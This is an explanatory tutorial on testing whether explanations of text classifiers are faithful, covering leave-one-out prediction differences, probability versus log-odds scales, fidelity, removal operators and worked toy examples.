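# Checking explanations of text models against prediction differences and marginal effects of words

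## What the check compares

An explanation of a text model is an account of which parts of a text led the model to its output. It simplifies a very large calculation, and methods differ in how they simplify it. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 would mean that both explanations ranked the inputs in the same order of importance. At least some of those explanations must mislead a reader who takes them at face value.

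One way to test an explanation is to change words in the text, rerun the model and compare the new output with what the explanation predicts. This comparison can use prediction differences or marginal effects. A prediction difference is the model's output on a text minus its output on the same text with one word removed. A marginal effect is the change in the output for a given change in one input while the others stay fixed, usually averaged over many documents. Both are measured from the model independently of the explanation, so they can show that the explanation is wrong. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) treats this independence as a requirement, because a check that could never refute an explanation would support almost any explanation.

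### Classifiers, words and tokens

The simplest text model to check is a classifier, a function f that takes a text x and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of classes, such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review. A threshold turns the probability into a decision, so a change of wording can shift the probability considerably without changing the decision. When there are several classes, *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) explains one class at a time and uses f(x) for the probability of that class.

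In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) use a classifier built on LegalBERT, a neural network pretrained on English legal text. Its input is the facts of a case before the European Court of Human Rights, and its output is ten numbers between 0 and 1, one for each article whose violation the applicant may have alleged. The classifier accepts at most 512 units of text. About 80% of the documents are longer, so they keep only the first 256 and last 256 units of each. Words in the discarded middle cannot affect the output, even if a lawyer would consider them important.

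Those units are tokens, the pieces that a program called a tokenizer cuts a text into before the model processes it. A token may be a word or a fragment of one. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) gives the example of "table", which can enter a model whole or as "ta" followed by "ble". People want explanations in words, but many methods score tokens, and there is no agreed way to convert token scores into word scores. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) adds up the scores of a word's tokens, while *Learning to Explain* (2026) takes the highest of them. If the two halves of a word score 0.3 and −0.2, the word gets 0.1 under the sum and 0.3 under the maximum. To compare models that cut the same text differently, *ABLE* (2026) spreads each token's score evenly over its characters and then adds up the character scores between one space and the next. A prediction difference for a whole word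 needs no conversion, because removing all of the word's tokens at once changes the output by a single amount.

### Scores and rules

Two kinds of explanation are common for text classifiers. The first is a set of attribution scores, which measure how much each word contributed to an output. One source of such scores is a surrogate, a simple model fitted to imitate the classifier's outputs. LIME, a method from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, fits a linear surrogate to the classifier's outputs on copies of one text with some words removed, and uses the surrogate's coefficients as the scores. The surrogate's input is only which words are present, even if the classifier itself uses far less readable features.

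The best-known example in the LIME paper is a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It was right on 94% of the posts held back from training, but LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words with no connection to either subject. The problem would not have been visible from accuracy alone. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

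The other kind is a rule-based explanation, which consists of one or more if-then statements that link the presence or absence of words to a class. A rule's precision is the share of texts meeting its condition that the model assigns to the rule's class, and its coverage is the share of texts that meet the condition. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) shows a rule of four words for a positive prediction, with a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.12. The rule comes from Anchors, a method that searches for a widely applicable rule above a chosen level of precision. Rules can also describe a whole classifier. *Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (2020) fits a decision tree to a classifier's outputs and reads the rules off the tree's branches.

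Scores and rules can differ on the same text and both be correct. Lopardo and Garreau (2022), in *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, built a classifier that returns "positive" if a review contains "good", or if it contains both "not" and "bad". On a review with all three words, LIME scores all three and puts "good" highest. Anchors returns only "good", because that word is enough for a positive prediction and makes the shorter rule. A reader who took the rule as a list of every word that matters would be wrong about this classifier. Anyone checking an explanation therefore first has to decide what it implies about a changed text.

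### Plausibility, fidelity and faithfulness

An explanation is plausible if a reader finds it sensible. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, which they describe as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also rule out comparing explanations with the words that human annotators marked as important, because annotators mark what ought to matter and the model may have used something else.

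An explanation can help people without being faithful to the model, so its usefulness is not a test of its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights bear no relation to how the model reached its output. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, accordingly lists utility as a separate dimension of quality, alongside plausibility and faithfulness.

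Fidelity is how often, or how closely, a surrogate or a rule reproduces the model's outputs. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, define it as one minus the expected disagreement between explanation and model over the distribution of the data. For yes-or-no decisions, this is the share of cases on which the two agree. For numerical outputs, Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, uses R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a surrogate that does no better than guessing the average output. Fidelity compares the explanation with the model, not with the true values. One of Eshbaugh's linear surrogates had an R² of 0.92 against a neural network that predicted medical insurance costs, but only 0.67 against the costs themselves. A linear regression fitted directly to the costs had an R² of 0.78.

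Many methods optimise fidelity because it needs no human judgement and yields a single number. Treating fidelity as evidence of faithfulness assumes, as Jacovi and Goldberg state explicitly, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. This assumption fails easily with ordinary text, because words tend to occur together and models that rely on different words can therefore make the same predictions.

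Suppose a classifier flags a customer's message as a complaint if and only if it contains the word "unhappy". Suppose also that 100 out of 1,000 messages contain "refund", and that "unhappy" occurs in 95 of those and in 5 of the other 900. The rule "if 'refund', then complaint" then has a precision of 95%. A surrogate that flags every message with "refund", and no others, disagrees with the classifier on 10 of the 1,000 messages, so its fidelity is 99%. Yet deleting "refund" never changes the classifier's output, so the prediction difference for "refund" is zero in all 100 messages that contain it.

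The rule can fail even on messages that contain "refund". If "unhappy" is deleted from a message that contains both words, the rule still predicts "complaint", but the classifier no longer flags the message. The rule therefore can't be defended on the grounds that it implies nothing about messages without "refund". It predicts the classifier's output correctly on messages as customers write them, but misdescribes what the classifier responds to.

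The 95% also depends on which texts are used. Lopardo and Garreau describe how Anchors estimates precision on altered copies of a single text, in which each word outside the rule has a 50% chance of being removed. On copies of a message with one "unhappy" in it, the precision of the "refund" rule would fall to about 50%, because half of those copies lack "unhappy".

Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still be potentially misleading, for example because it leaves out features that the model relies on and users would object to. This can happen whenever the remaining features are enough to reconstruct the missing ones. They then built a classifier for bail decisions that used race and gender, and a set of rules that imitated it but cited prior jail terms and failures to appear in court instead. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more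 likely to trust the classifier if they saw those rules than if they saw the classifier itself.

Some researchers therefore ask for more than matching outputs. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) distinguishes external fidelity, which is how well the surrogate's outputs agree with the model's, from internal fidelity, which concerns how the surrogate arrives at them. For models of tabular data, *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) requires a rule to track the model's outputs and to still match after an intervention that keeps only the components the rule names. The "refund" rule would pass the first test but fail a version of the second that keeps only the words the rule names, instead of components.

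### Faithfulness relative to an intervention

"The model's actual reasoning" is hard to measure, and a more recent definition replaces it with something measurable. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) defines whether an attribution is faithful with respect to a model, a family of interventions and a tolerance ξ. An intervention is a specified change, such as replacing one token with a mask, and the family is the set of changes considered. The definition has two conditions.

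Agreement requires the attribution to predict the effect of each intervention before anyone carries it out:

|observed change − predicted change| ≤ ξ

The check compares the observed change, found by running the model with and without the intervention, to the change predicted from the attribution scores alone. Madsen and colleagues measure both on the logit, the raw score that a model computes before converting it to a probability.

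The check is valid only if the model was trained on texts altered in the same way, or if its training included an explicit term for them. Otherwise, an altered text, such as a sentence with a word missing from the middle, may be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the model's training data. The output may then change because the sentence is odd, which reveals little about the removed word.

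In the complaints example, suppose the family of changes consists of deleting any single word. An attribution that gives "refund" a score of 2 predicts a change of 2 when that word is deleted. The observed change is 0, so the attribution fails for every tolerance ξ below 2. It would pass with a tolerance of 3, but a large tolerance can also let uninformative explanations pass. An explanation that scores every word at zero satisfies agreement as soon as ξ exceeds the largest effect in the family. The choice of family matters just as much, because an attribution can predict the effect of deleting any one word and still be badly wrong about deleting two together. A claim that an explanation is faithful is therefore incomplete unless it specifies both the family of changes and the tolerance.

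Madsen and colleagues have a stake in the validity condition, because they wrote the definition to support their own model, Steerling-8B. Its training includes masked text, so masking a token is a valid intervention by design. They count the usual word-removal tests of other models as violations of validity. Applied strictly, the condition would leave many existing classifiers with no valid test of this kind. It seems more useful to treat validity as a matter of degree and ask how much a result depends on how unusual the altered text is. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's view that perfect faithfulness is probably out of reach and that researchers should measure how faithful an explanation is for a given task or region of inputs.

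*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) offers a general form for such measurements. An evaluation specifies which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to assess the explanation on each comparison, and how to combine the assessments into one value. Improving the assessment of any single comparison must never lower the combined value. The model stays fixed, which excludes tests that retrain it without certain features. A check for agreement within a tolerance fits this form if it marks each comparison as pass or fail and requires all of them to pass. Averaging the errors instead would give a graded score, and the two methods can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

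### A toy classifier

With a real classifier nobody knows the right explanation in advance. A very small one avoids this difficulty, because its formula shows exactly which words it responds to and how. The following classifier estimates the probability that a restaurant review is positive:

p(positive) = sigmoid(s)

The score s starts at −2. It rises by 4 if the review contains "excellent", "superb" or both, and falls by 1 if it contains "slow". Other words and word order have no effect.

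The sigmoid function turns a score of any size into a number between 0 and 1:

sigmoid(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, positive scores give higher probabilities, and negative scores give lower ones. The score s is the log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of the odds p / (1 − p), where p is the probability that the review is positive. Adding 1 to the score always multiplies the odds by e, about 2.718, but the effect on the probability depends on the starting point. Going from s = 0 to s = 1 raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.731, while going from s = 4 to s = 5 raises it only from 0.982 to 0.993. The same change can therefore be large in log-odds and negligible in probability, so a tolerance such as ξ is ambiguous unless its scale is stated.

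The review "Excellent food and superb wine, but slow service" contains all three words, so s = −2 + 4 − 1 = 1. The odds are about 2.718 to 1, and p(positive) = 2.718 / 3.718 = 0.731. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier labels the review positive.

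## Computing the prediction difference for one word

The prediction difference is older than the neural networks on which researchers now mostly use it. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko (2008), in *Explaining Classifications For Individual Instances*, defined it for classifiers whose input is a list of attributes, such as the columns of a table. For a case x and its attribute i, the definition is:

prediction difference = f(x) − f(x without attribute i)

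As before, f(x) is the probability of one chosen class. Most classifiers need a value for every attribute, so computing the second term requires simulating a missing attribute. Gu and Tresp explain in *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications* (2019) that a practical way to do this is to run the classifier with each possible value of the attribute and average the outputs. The 2008 method weights each value by how common it is. With text, people more often delete the word or replace it with a mask token.

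### Three scales

Let p be the probability of the chosen class when the classifier has the attribute, and q the probability when it does not. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko compared p and q on three scales:

- probability difference: p − q
- information difference: log₂ p − log₂ q
- weight of evidence: log₂(p / (1 − p)) − log₂(q / (1 − q))

A probability difference of 0.2 is 20 percentage points. The information difference is the change in the number of bits still needed to find out that the class is correct. The weight of evidence is the difference in log-odds. It is also in bits because its logarithm has base 2. Multiplying it by 0.693 converts it to natural log-odds.

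In the worked example, a class C is true if A1 is 1 and A2 equals A3. The case (1, 0, 0, 1) meets both conditions, so a classifier that has learned the formula perfectly gives C a probability of 1. Without A1, it gives 0.5, the average of 1 (if A1 is 1) and 0 (if A1 is 0). The probability difference for A1 is therefore 0.5. The difference is also 0.5 for A2 and for A3, and it is 0 for the fourth attribute, which the formula doesn't use.

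On the other two scales, the prediction difference for A1 is 0.92 bits of information and 4.09 bits of evidence. Both figures are consistent with a Laplace correction, which adds one imaginary case to each class. With 16 real cases, one for each combination of four binary attributes, the correction changes a probability of 1 to 17/18. The odds are then 17 to 1, and log₂ 17 is 4.09. Without the correction, the information difference would be log₂ 1 − log₂ 0.5, which is exactly 1, and the evidence difference would be infinite. With 1,000 cases instead of 16, the corrected evidence difference would be 9.97 bits, although the classifier would treat A1 in the same way. When a model is almost certain, the size of a log-odds difference can depend heavily on how the user handles probabilities of 0 and 1.

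Both logarithmic scales are still in use. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes the 2008 method as a precursor of Prediction Difference Analysis, a 2017 method that scores parts of an image by the difference in log-odds. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) scores a token of a prompt by the logarithm of a ratio between two probabilities of the model's response. This score is related to the information difference.

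### A test with known answers

Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko also tested whether prediction differences give the right explanation. They trained five kinds of classifier on five artificial problems, for which they could work out the true contribution of each attribute, and measured the distance between these contributions and the prediction differences. The distance was small when the learning method suited the problem. For example, in the parity problem, where the class depends on whether the number of ones is odd or even, the distance was 0.01 for a decision tree and 0.39 for naive Bayes, which treats each attribute as a separate piece of evidence.

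Naive Bayes cannot learn parity, because no single attribute carries any information about the class. Its output therefore hardly responds to the attributes, and small prediction differences describe it correctly. The "true" contributions describe the problem, which this classifier never learned, so the 0.39 is not evidence that prediction differences misdescribe the model. It shows only that they don't measure whether the model is right. The 0.01 is more informative, because it comes from a model that had learned the problem and whose correct explanation was known.

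Robnik-Šikonja later described an implementation in *Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction* (2018), where he called the method EXPLAIN. The method treats the classifier as a black box, so extending it from tabular data to text required no new mathematics.

### The steps for a text

In a text, the words take the place of the attributes. The procedure, usually called leave-one-out, is short:

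1. Choose the output to track, such as the probability of one class.
2. Run the model on the complete text and record that output.
3. Remove one word, run the model on what remains and record the output again.
4. Subtract the output without the word from the output with it.
5. Put the word back and repeat steps 3 and 4 for each of the other words.

Most of the decisions are in step 1. One option is to use the probability of the class that the model predicts for the complete text. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Looking Back at Model Explanations* (Chen, Du and Ji, 2022) uses this probability for BERT and RoBERTa, two widely used pretrained language models. The class has to stay fixed, so if removing a word changes the prediction from positive to negative, the score is still the fall in the probability of "positive".

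Another option is the gold class, which is the correct answer according to the dataset. It differs from the predicted class only when the model is wrong. With two classes, every score then changes sign, so a word that pushed the model towards its mistake has a negative score instead of a positive one. The gold class is useful for studying errors, but it requires a labelled text. A user can also track the same class in every text. *Behind the [MASK]* (2026), on a system for detecting dementia, always measures the probability of dementia.

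Any of these probabilities can be converted to log-odds. The crudest output is a label flip, which is 1 if removing the word changes the predicted class and 0 otherwise. It matches what a user of the classifier sees, but most words in most texts will score 0.

Because step 4 subtracts the output without the word, a positive score means the word supported the class, and a negative score means it counted against the class. Chen and colleagues call words with negative scores "uncertain words" because they lower the model's confidence. In their example, a classifier correctly predicts "positive" with 69% confidence, which rises to 93% when "dreadful" and "hard" are both removed.

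The subtraction must be reversed if the output is a loss, which grows as the prediction gets worse. *Explaining by Removing* gives the example of CXPlain, which computes the loss without a feature minus the loss with it, so that a helpful feature still has a positive score. Anyone comparing scores from two programs should first check which way each one subtracts, because opposite conventions make matching scores look like complete disagreement.

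### Repeated words, split words and cost

Step 3 is ambiguous if a word occurs twice. Roemling, Scherrer and Miletić (2024), in *Explainability of machine learning approaches in forensic linguistics*, used leave-one-out on classifiers that predict which German-speaking region a social media post comes from. They removed all occurrences of a word together, whereas an earlier version of their method removed one occurrence at a time and kept the largest difference.

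When a word occurs more than once, removing one occurrence or all of them can decide whether the word has any effect. The toy classifier of restaurant reviews registers only whether "slow" is present, not how often it occurs. In the review "Slow waiter, slow kitchen", removing just one "slow" leaves the score s at −3, because the other remains. Removing both raises it to −2. An explanation that lists "slow" once, as a word, should be checked by removing every occurrence, while a heat map that colours each position separately should be checked by removing them one at a time.

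Some researchers average the scores of the separate occurrences instead. *Behind the [MASK]* reports both the mean of the signed scores and the mean of their absolute values. If two occurrences of a word score 0.2 and −0.2, the signed mean is 0 and the absolute mean is 0.2, so the signed mean alone would not show that the occurrences affect the prediction in opposite directions.

Words that the tokenizer splits are easier to handle, as long as the user removes all of a word's tokens at once. If the user removes them one at a time, the prediction differences for the tokens may not add up to the difference for the whole word.

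Deleting a word from a long document can change what other text the classifier reads. For example, the classifier of human rights cases by El Kacemi and colleagues cuts out the middle of a long document. If someone deletes a word near the beginning before the document is cut, a token from the middle moves into the part that the classifier reads. The measured difference then includes the effect of the added token as well as that of the deleted word. Replacing the word with the same number of mask tokens avoids this problem, and so does cutting the document before deleting the word.

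A text of n words requires n + 1 runs of the model, one on the complete text and one with each word removed. The runs are independent, so a computer can process many of them at once. Each run also takes longer on a longer text, so doubling the length increases the total work roughly fourfold or more.

Roemling and colleagues used a test set of 100,000 posts for five regions, with an average length of about 11.5 tokens. They removed words only from posts that the classifier labelled correctly, and in development it was right on about 48%. That comes to 100,000 runs on complete posts and roughly 550,000 more on posts with a word removed. This is manageable for short posts, but a court judgment of several thousand words would need several thousand runs alone.

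A faster approximation uses the gradient, which measures how the output responds to very small changes in the numbers that represent each word. As Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber explain in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018), the gradient simulates removing a word by treating the model as linear in that word. One calculation covers all the words, but the result can be far off if the model is strongly nonlinear between the input with the word and the input without it.

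### The toy review

The review "Excellent food and superb wine, but slow service" has eight words, so leave-one-out takes nine runs of the toy classifier.

| Word removed | s | p(positive) | Difference in probability | Difference in natural log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 0.731 | | |
| "excellent" | 1 | 0.731 | 0 | 0 |
| "superb" | 1 | 0.731 | 0 | 0 |
| "slow" | 2 | 0.881 | −0.150 | −1 |
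| any other word | 1 | 0.731 | 0 | 0 |

Removing any single word leaves the label unchanged, and only removing "slow" changes the probability. The probability rises, so the score for "slow" is negative. On the log-odds scale, the score is exactly −1, the value the formula assigns to the word. "Excellent" and "superb" both score 0, the same as "food", because either one is enough without the other.

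The zeros correctly show that removing any one of these words doesn't change the prediction, but it would be wrong to conclude that the classifier doesn't use any of them. An attribution that ranked "excellent" first would fail a check against these numbers, even though the classifier would label the review negative without the praise.

When the user switches between two classes, the information difference changes in both sign and size, while the differences on the other two scales change only in sign. For "slow", the information difference is −0.27 bits if the tracked class is "positive" and 1.17 bits if it is "negative". A report of bits therefore needs to name the class.

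### How the method reached neural text models

Leave-one-out came into use for neural text models in 2016. That February, *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks* presented omission scores, which measure how far a network's vector for a sentence moves when one word is removed. In one image caption, "pizza" had the highest score. Without it, the network retrieved a picture of a table with salad-like dishes instead of a pizza. A distance between vectors has no sign, so an omission score does not show whether a word counts for or against a class.

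Ten months later, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, measured the effect on the probability of the correct label. Both Wallace and colleagues and Chen and colleagues cite this paper for leave-one-out. Li and colleagues trained three networks to grade sentences from film reviews on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. They then erased each word and calculated the relative change in L, the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct label:

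score = (L without the word − L with the word) / L with the word

This subtraction is in the opposite order from the one printed in the paper, because the printed order would give helpful words negative scores and the paper's tables show positive ones.

The most accurate network was a bidirectional LSTM, which reads a sentence in both directions. "Excellent" had an average score of 6.8 in that network, 4.9 in an LSTM that reads in one direction and 1.9 in a simpler recurrent network. Li and colleagues concluded that the bidirectional network was more sensitive to words that indicate sentiment.

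Dividing by L makes this conclusion less certain. L is close to zero when the model gives the correct label a probability near 1, so a small drop in that probability can produce a very large score. "Masterpiece" had an average score of 104 in the bidirectional network. For a single sentence, a score of about that size could mean that the probability fell from 0.99 to 0.35, or only from 0.999 to 0.90. Some of the gap between the networks may therefore come from how confident they were to begin with.

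The negative scores are more useful because they point to mistakes. "Revelatory" scored −0.90 in the negative sentence "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams". Erasing the word cut L by 90%, which would raise a correct-label probability of 0.1, for instance, to 0.79. "Skip" scored −0.83 in a positive sentence in which the reviewer urges readers to "skip work" and see the film. In both sentences the network seems to have relied on what the word usually signals and missed its role in context. Li and colleagues found similar errors with irony and with phrases such as "should be enjoying".

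### How the scale can reorder words

Log-odds always rise when probability rises. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) notes that probability levels off at 1, while log-odds have no upper limit. Within a single text, every subtraction starts from the same output on the complete text. The signed ranking of words is therefore the same on all three scales, and the word whose removal leaves the lowest probability always has the highest score.

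When words are ranked by the size of their effect, ignoring sign, as in a heat map of the "most important" words, the ranking can differ between probability and log-odds. Suppose a classifier gives a review a probability of 0.90. Without "good" the probability is 0.80, and without "dull" it is 0.97. In probability, "good" has the larger effect, 0.10 against −0.07. In natural log-odds, "dull" has the larger effect, −1.28 against 0.81. The probability is already close to 1, so removing a word can raise it by at most 0.10 but can lower it by up to 0.90.

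Measuring differences in probability also affects comparisons between texts. In the toy classifier, "slow" always lowers the log-odds by 1. But it lowers the probability by 0.150 in the review above and by only 0.072 in the review "Slow service", where the probability is low with or without it. A user comparing these differences might wrongly conclude that the classifier treats "slow" differently in the two texts.

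*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) gives a more extreme case. The output is the sigmoid of x₁ + x₂, and both inputs are 0 by default. The paper's method, DeepLIFT, divides the change in output among the inputs. If x₁ is 50 and x₂ is 0, then x₁ scores 0.5. If both are 100, x₁ scores only 0.25, although its contribution to the sum has doubled. Leave-one-out does even worse when measured in probability, because the score of x₁ drops from 0.5 to practically 0. When measured in log-odds, the leave-one-out score rises from 50 to 100.

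*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a similar warning about measuring probabilities in experiments that overwrite a network's internal values.

### Small differences and saturated outputs

An output is saturated if removing evidence for it hardly changes it. One cause is the function at the end of the model that converts scores to probabilities. For a small change in log-odds, the change in probability is approximately:

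change in p ≈ p(1 − p) × change in log-odds

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.0001 when p is 0.9999. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) derives the same factor for gradients and notes that it approaches 0 as the output approaches 1. A word can therefore change the model's internal score a lot while barely changing the probability.

Gu and Tresp give an example using a photograph of two zebras and five image classifiers. One classifier, VGG16, gave the class "zebra" a probability of 0.9999, which fell to 0.9995 when a zebra's head was removed. The difference is only 0.0004, but the odds fell from about 9,999 to 1 to about 1,999 to 1, a drop of 1.6 in natural log-odds. Because the probabilities are rounded to four decimal places, the true drop could be well above or below 1.6. For AlexNet, all the probabilities were 0.9999 to four places,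 and converting them to log-odds cannot recover differences lost to rounding. Anyone computing prediction differences should save the outputs at full precision.

When all the differences are tiny, their ranking is also unreliable. In a photograph of a tiger, the method marked the background grass as relevant. Gu and Tresp suggest that removing part of the tiger barely lowered the output, so a slight drop from removing some background was enough to make the grass stand out.

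Redundant evidence also causes saturation, and log-odds do not help with it. Gu and Tresp use a classifier whose output is the largest of three inputs, each 0 or 1. For the input (1, 1, 0) the output is 1, and removing any one input leaves it at 1, so all three have a prediction difference of zero. "Excellent" and "superb" behave the same way in the toy review. Gu and Tresp also repeated the zebra experiment on the raw scores, before their conversion to probabilities, and found that some networks, including Inception_V3 and ResNet, were still saturated.

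Comparing the two scales can therefore narrow down the cause of a small probability difference. If the probability difference is close to 0 but the log-odds difference is large, the model responds to the word, but the conversion to probability makes the effect look small. If both are 0, either the model ignores the word or something else in the text makes up for its absence. Removing one word at a time cannot distinguish between these two cases.

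### Log-odds, raw scores and probabilities

Log-odds are easy to confuse with logits, the raw scores that a model converts to probabilities. This conversion usually uses the softmax function, which makes the probabilities of all classes add up to 1. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* notes that subtracting the same amount from every logit leaves these probabilities unchanged. If removing a word lowers every class's logit by 2, the difference in the predicted class's logit is 2, but the difference in its log-odds is 0. Log-odds calculated from the probabilities are therefore unaffected by such shifts.

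*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that current attribution methods generally do not distinguish clearly between explaining logits and explaining probabilities.

Papers disagree on whether logits or probabilities are better. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) uses logits, because scores based on probabilities vanish when a language model is very confident of the next token. It acknowledges that this choice misses parts of the model that work by suppressing an answer. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), switching from probabilities to logits worsened the results in all nine combinations of image dataset and classifier, although the ranking of the methods compared stayed the same. Both papers study methods that pass scores or gradients back through a network, where numerical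 stability matters, so they are weak evidence about leave-one-out.

The best scale for checking an explanation is the one used for its predictions. If a surrogate's coefficients predict changes in probability, the measured differences should be in probability too. Log-odds are better for comparing a word's effect between texts with very different outputs. The same n + 1 runs are enough to compute and report both.

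### Nearest neighbours in place of confidence

Wallace and colleagues argued in 2018 that a change in the predicted probability may be a poor guide to whether an important word is missing, because neural networks are often far too confident, even on meaningless text. They replaced the probability with a measure from a method called deep k-nearest neighbours. The method stores the network's internal representations of every training text, layer by layer. For a new text, it finds the most similar stored representations in each layer (75 in this study). Conformity is the share of these neighbours that belong to the predicted class, and a word's score is the fall in conformity when the word is removed.

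The change hardly affected accuracy. An LSTM classified 86.7% of film reviews correctly with its usual output and 86.6% with neighbours. The explanations became sparser. In an average sentence of about 20 words, leave-one-out highlighted 5.79 words when it used confidence and 3.65 when it used conformity.

They also tested "terribly", which usually sounds negative but only adds emphasis in a phrase such as "terribly charismatic". They put it in front of words of praise in 66 positive examples and ranked all the words in each sentence from most negative to most positive. Its average rank was 1.68 by confidence, close to the most negative word, and 7.9 by conformity. Temperature scaling, which adjusts the network's overall confidence with a single constant, did not help. This is expected with two classes, because it divides every log-odds difference by the same number and leaves the order of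 the words unchanged.

Wallace and colleagues count these results as improvements because the highlights agree better with how people read the sentences. Jacovi and Goldberg would call this evidence of plausibility. If removing "terribly" raises the classifier's confidence, a negative score for the word accurately reflects a flaw in the classifier, and a method that hides the flaw is worse for checking purposes.

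Another of their experiments is less open to this objection. It used a dataset of sentence pairs in which certain words give away the answer, whatever the other sentence says. For instance, "no" suggests that the two sentences contradict each other. Its average rank among the most important words was 2.53 by conformity and 5.74 by confidence. This suggests that conformity is better at exposing such shortcuts, provided the networks were using them, an assumption based on earlier work.

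Conformity scores are prediction differences for a modified classifier, because deep k-nearest neighbours bases its predictions on the neighbours instead of the network's final layer. If an organisation uses the original classifier, a check on its explanations has to measure changes in the original output, however overconfident it is. Conformity can also miss redundant words. When a review praises a film in four separate ways, removing one of them barely changes the neighbours, and Wallace and colleagues found that in such cases sometimes no word received a significant score.

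## What stands in for the removed word

A text model has no input that marks a word as present but unknown, so removing a word just produces another text, which the model processes as if it were complete. Removing "slow" from the review "Slow service" leaves "Service", and the model returns its output for that one-word review. A prediction difference therefore depends on the removal operator, the procedure used to represent the word's absence.

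### Five removal operators

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) compares five ways of removing a word. Each changes something besides the word, so the resulting prediction differences don't all measure the same thing.

| Operator | What else changes | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Length, the positions of later words, often the grammar | The effect of leaving the word out of the text |
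| Unknown or mask token | A special symbol appears; length and positions stay the same | The effect of hiding which word is there, if the model has learned that the symbol means this |
| Zero embedding | A vector that belongs to no word appears; length and positions stay the same | The effect of blanking the word's numerical representation |
| Attention masking | The model redistributes its attention over the other words; their positions stay the same | The effect of stopping other words from drawing on this one |
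| Sampled replacement | Another word brings in its own meaning; the grammar mostly survives | The effect of this word compared with others that could stand there |

The side effects of deleting a word depend on the word. Deleting "not" from "The food was not cold" reverses the meaning but leaves a grammatical sentence. If "was" is deleted instead, the sentence becomes ungrammatical, and the broken grammar may affect the model's output more than the loss of "was" itself.

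Whether a mask token works depends on how the model was trained. BERT was pretrained partly by predicting words hidden behind this token, but the later training that turns it into a classifier normally uses complete texts. Autoregressive models, which predict each token from the ones before it, are usually trained without a mask token.

An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model, and the zero operator sets all of them to 0. In *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) use "zero erasure" for a different operation, which inserts token number 0 of BERT's vocabulary. This is the padding token, used to bring short texts up to a common length, and its embedding need not be zero.

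Attention masking works only in transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT and most current language models. At each position, a transformer computes a weighted average of information from other positions. Attention masking sets the removed word's weight to 0 and scales up the remaining weights so that they add up to 1. The *Supplement to "The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods"* notes that the remaining words keep their original position numbers, which they would lose if the word were deleted.

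Deleting "slow" from a review has the same effect on the toy restaurant-review classifier as replacing it with a mask token, because the formula ignores word order and uses only three words. Replacing "slow" with another word can give a different result, even with this classifier.

### Averaging over possible replacements

A single replacement would make the score depend on the choice of that one word. The marginalised prediction instead averages the model's output over many replacements:

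q = Σ P(w) × f(x with w in place of the removed word)

The sum runs over the candidate words w, and P(w) is the weight of each. The prediction difference is then f(x) − q.

Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko's 2008 method sets P(w) to how often a value occurs in the training data, regardless of the rest of the case. In text, this gives "the" a large weight even in places where no writer would put it. Input marginalisation, the method of Kim and colleagues, takes the weights from the context instead. It hides the word behind a mask token, uses BERT to estimate how likely each token of the vocabulary is in that position, and runs the classifier with each candidate in place of the mask, so the classifier never receives the mask token.

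To see how much the weights matter, take the review "A wonderful evening with excellent service". The toy classifier gives it a score s of 2 and a probability of 0.881. Suppose that only three words could replace "excellent", with these invented weights:

| Replacement | p(positive) | Weight in context | Weight by frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 0.881 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| "friendly" | 0.119 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
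| "slow" | 0.047 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

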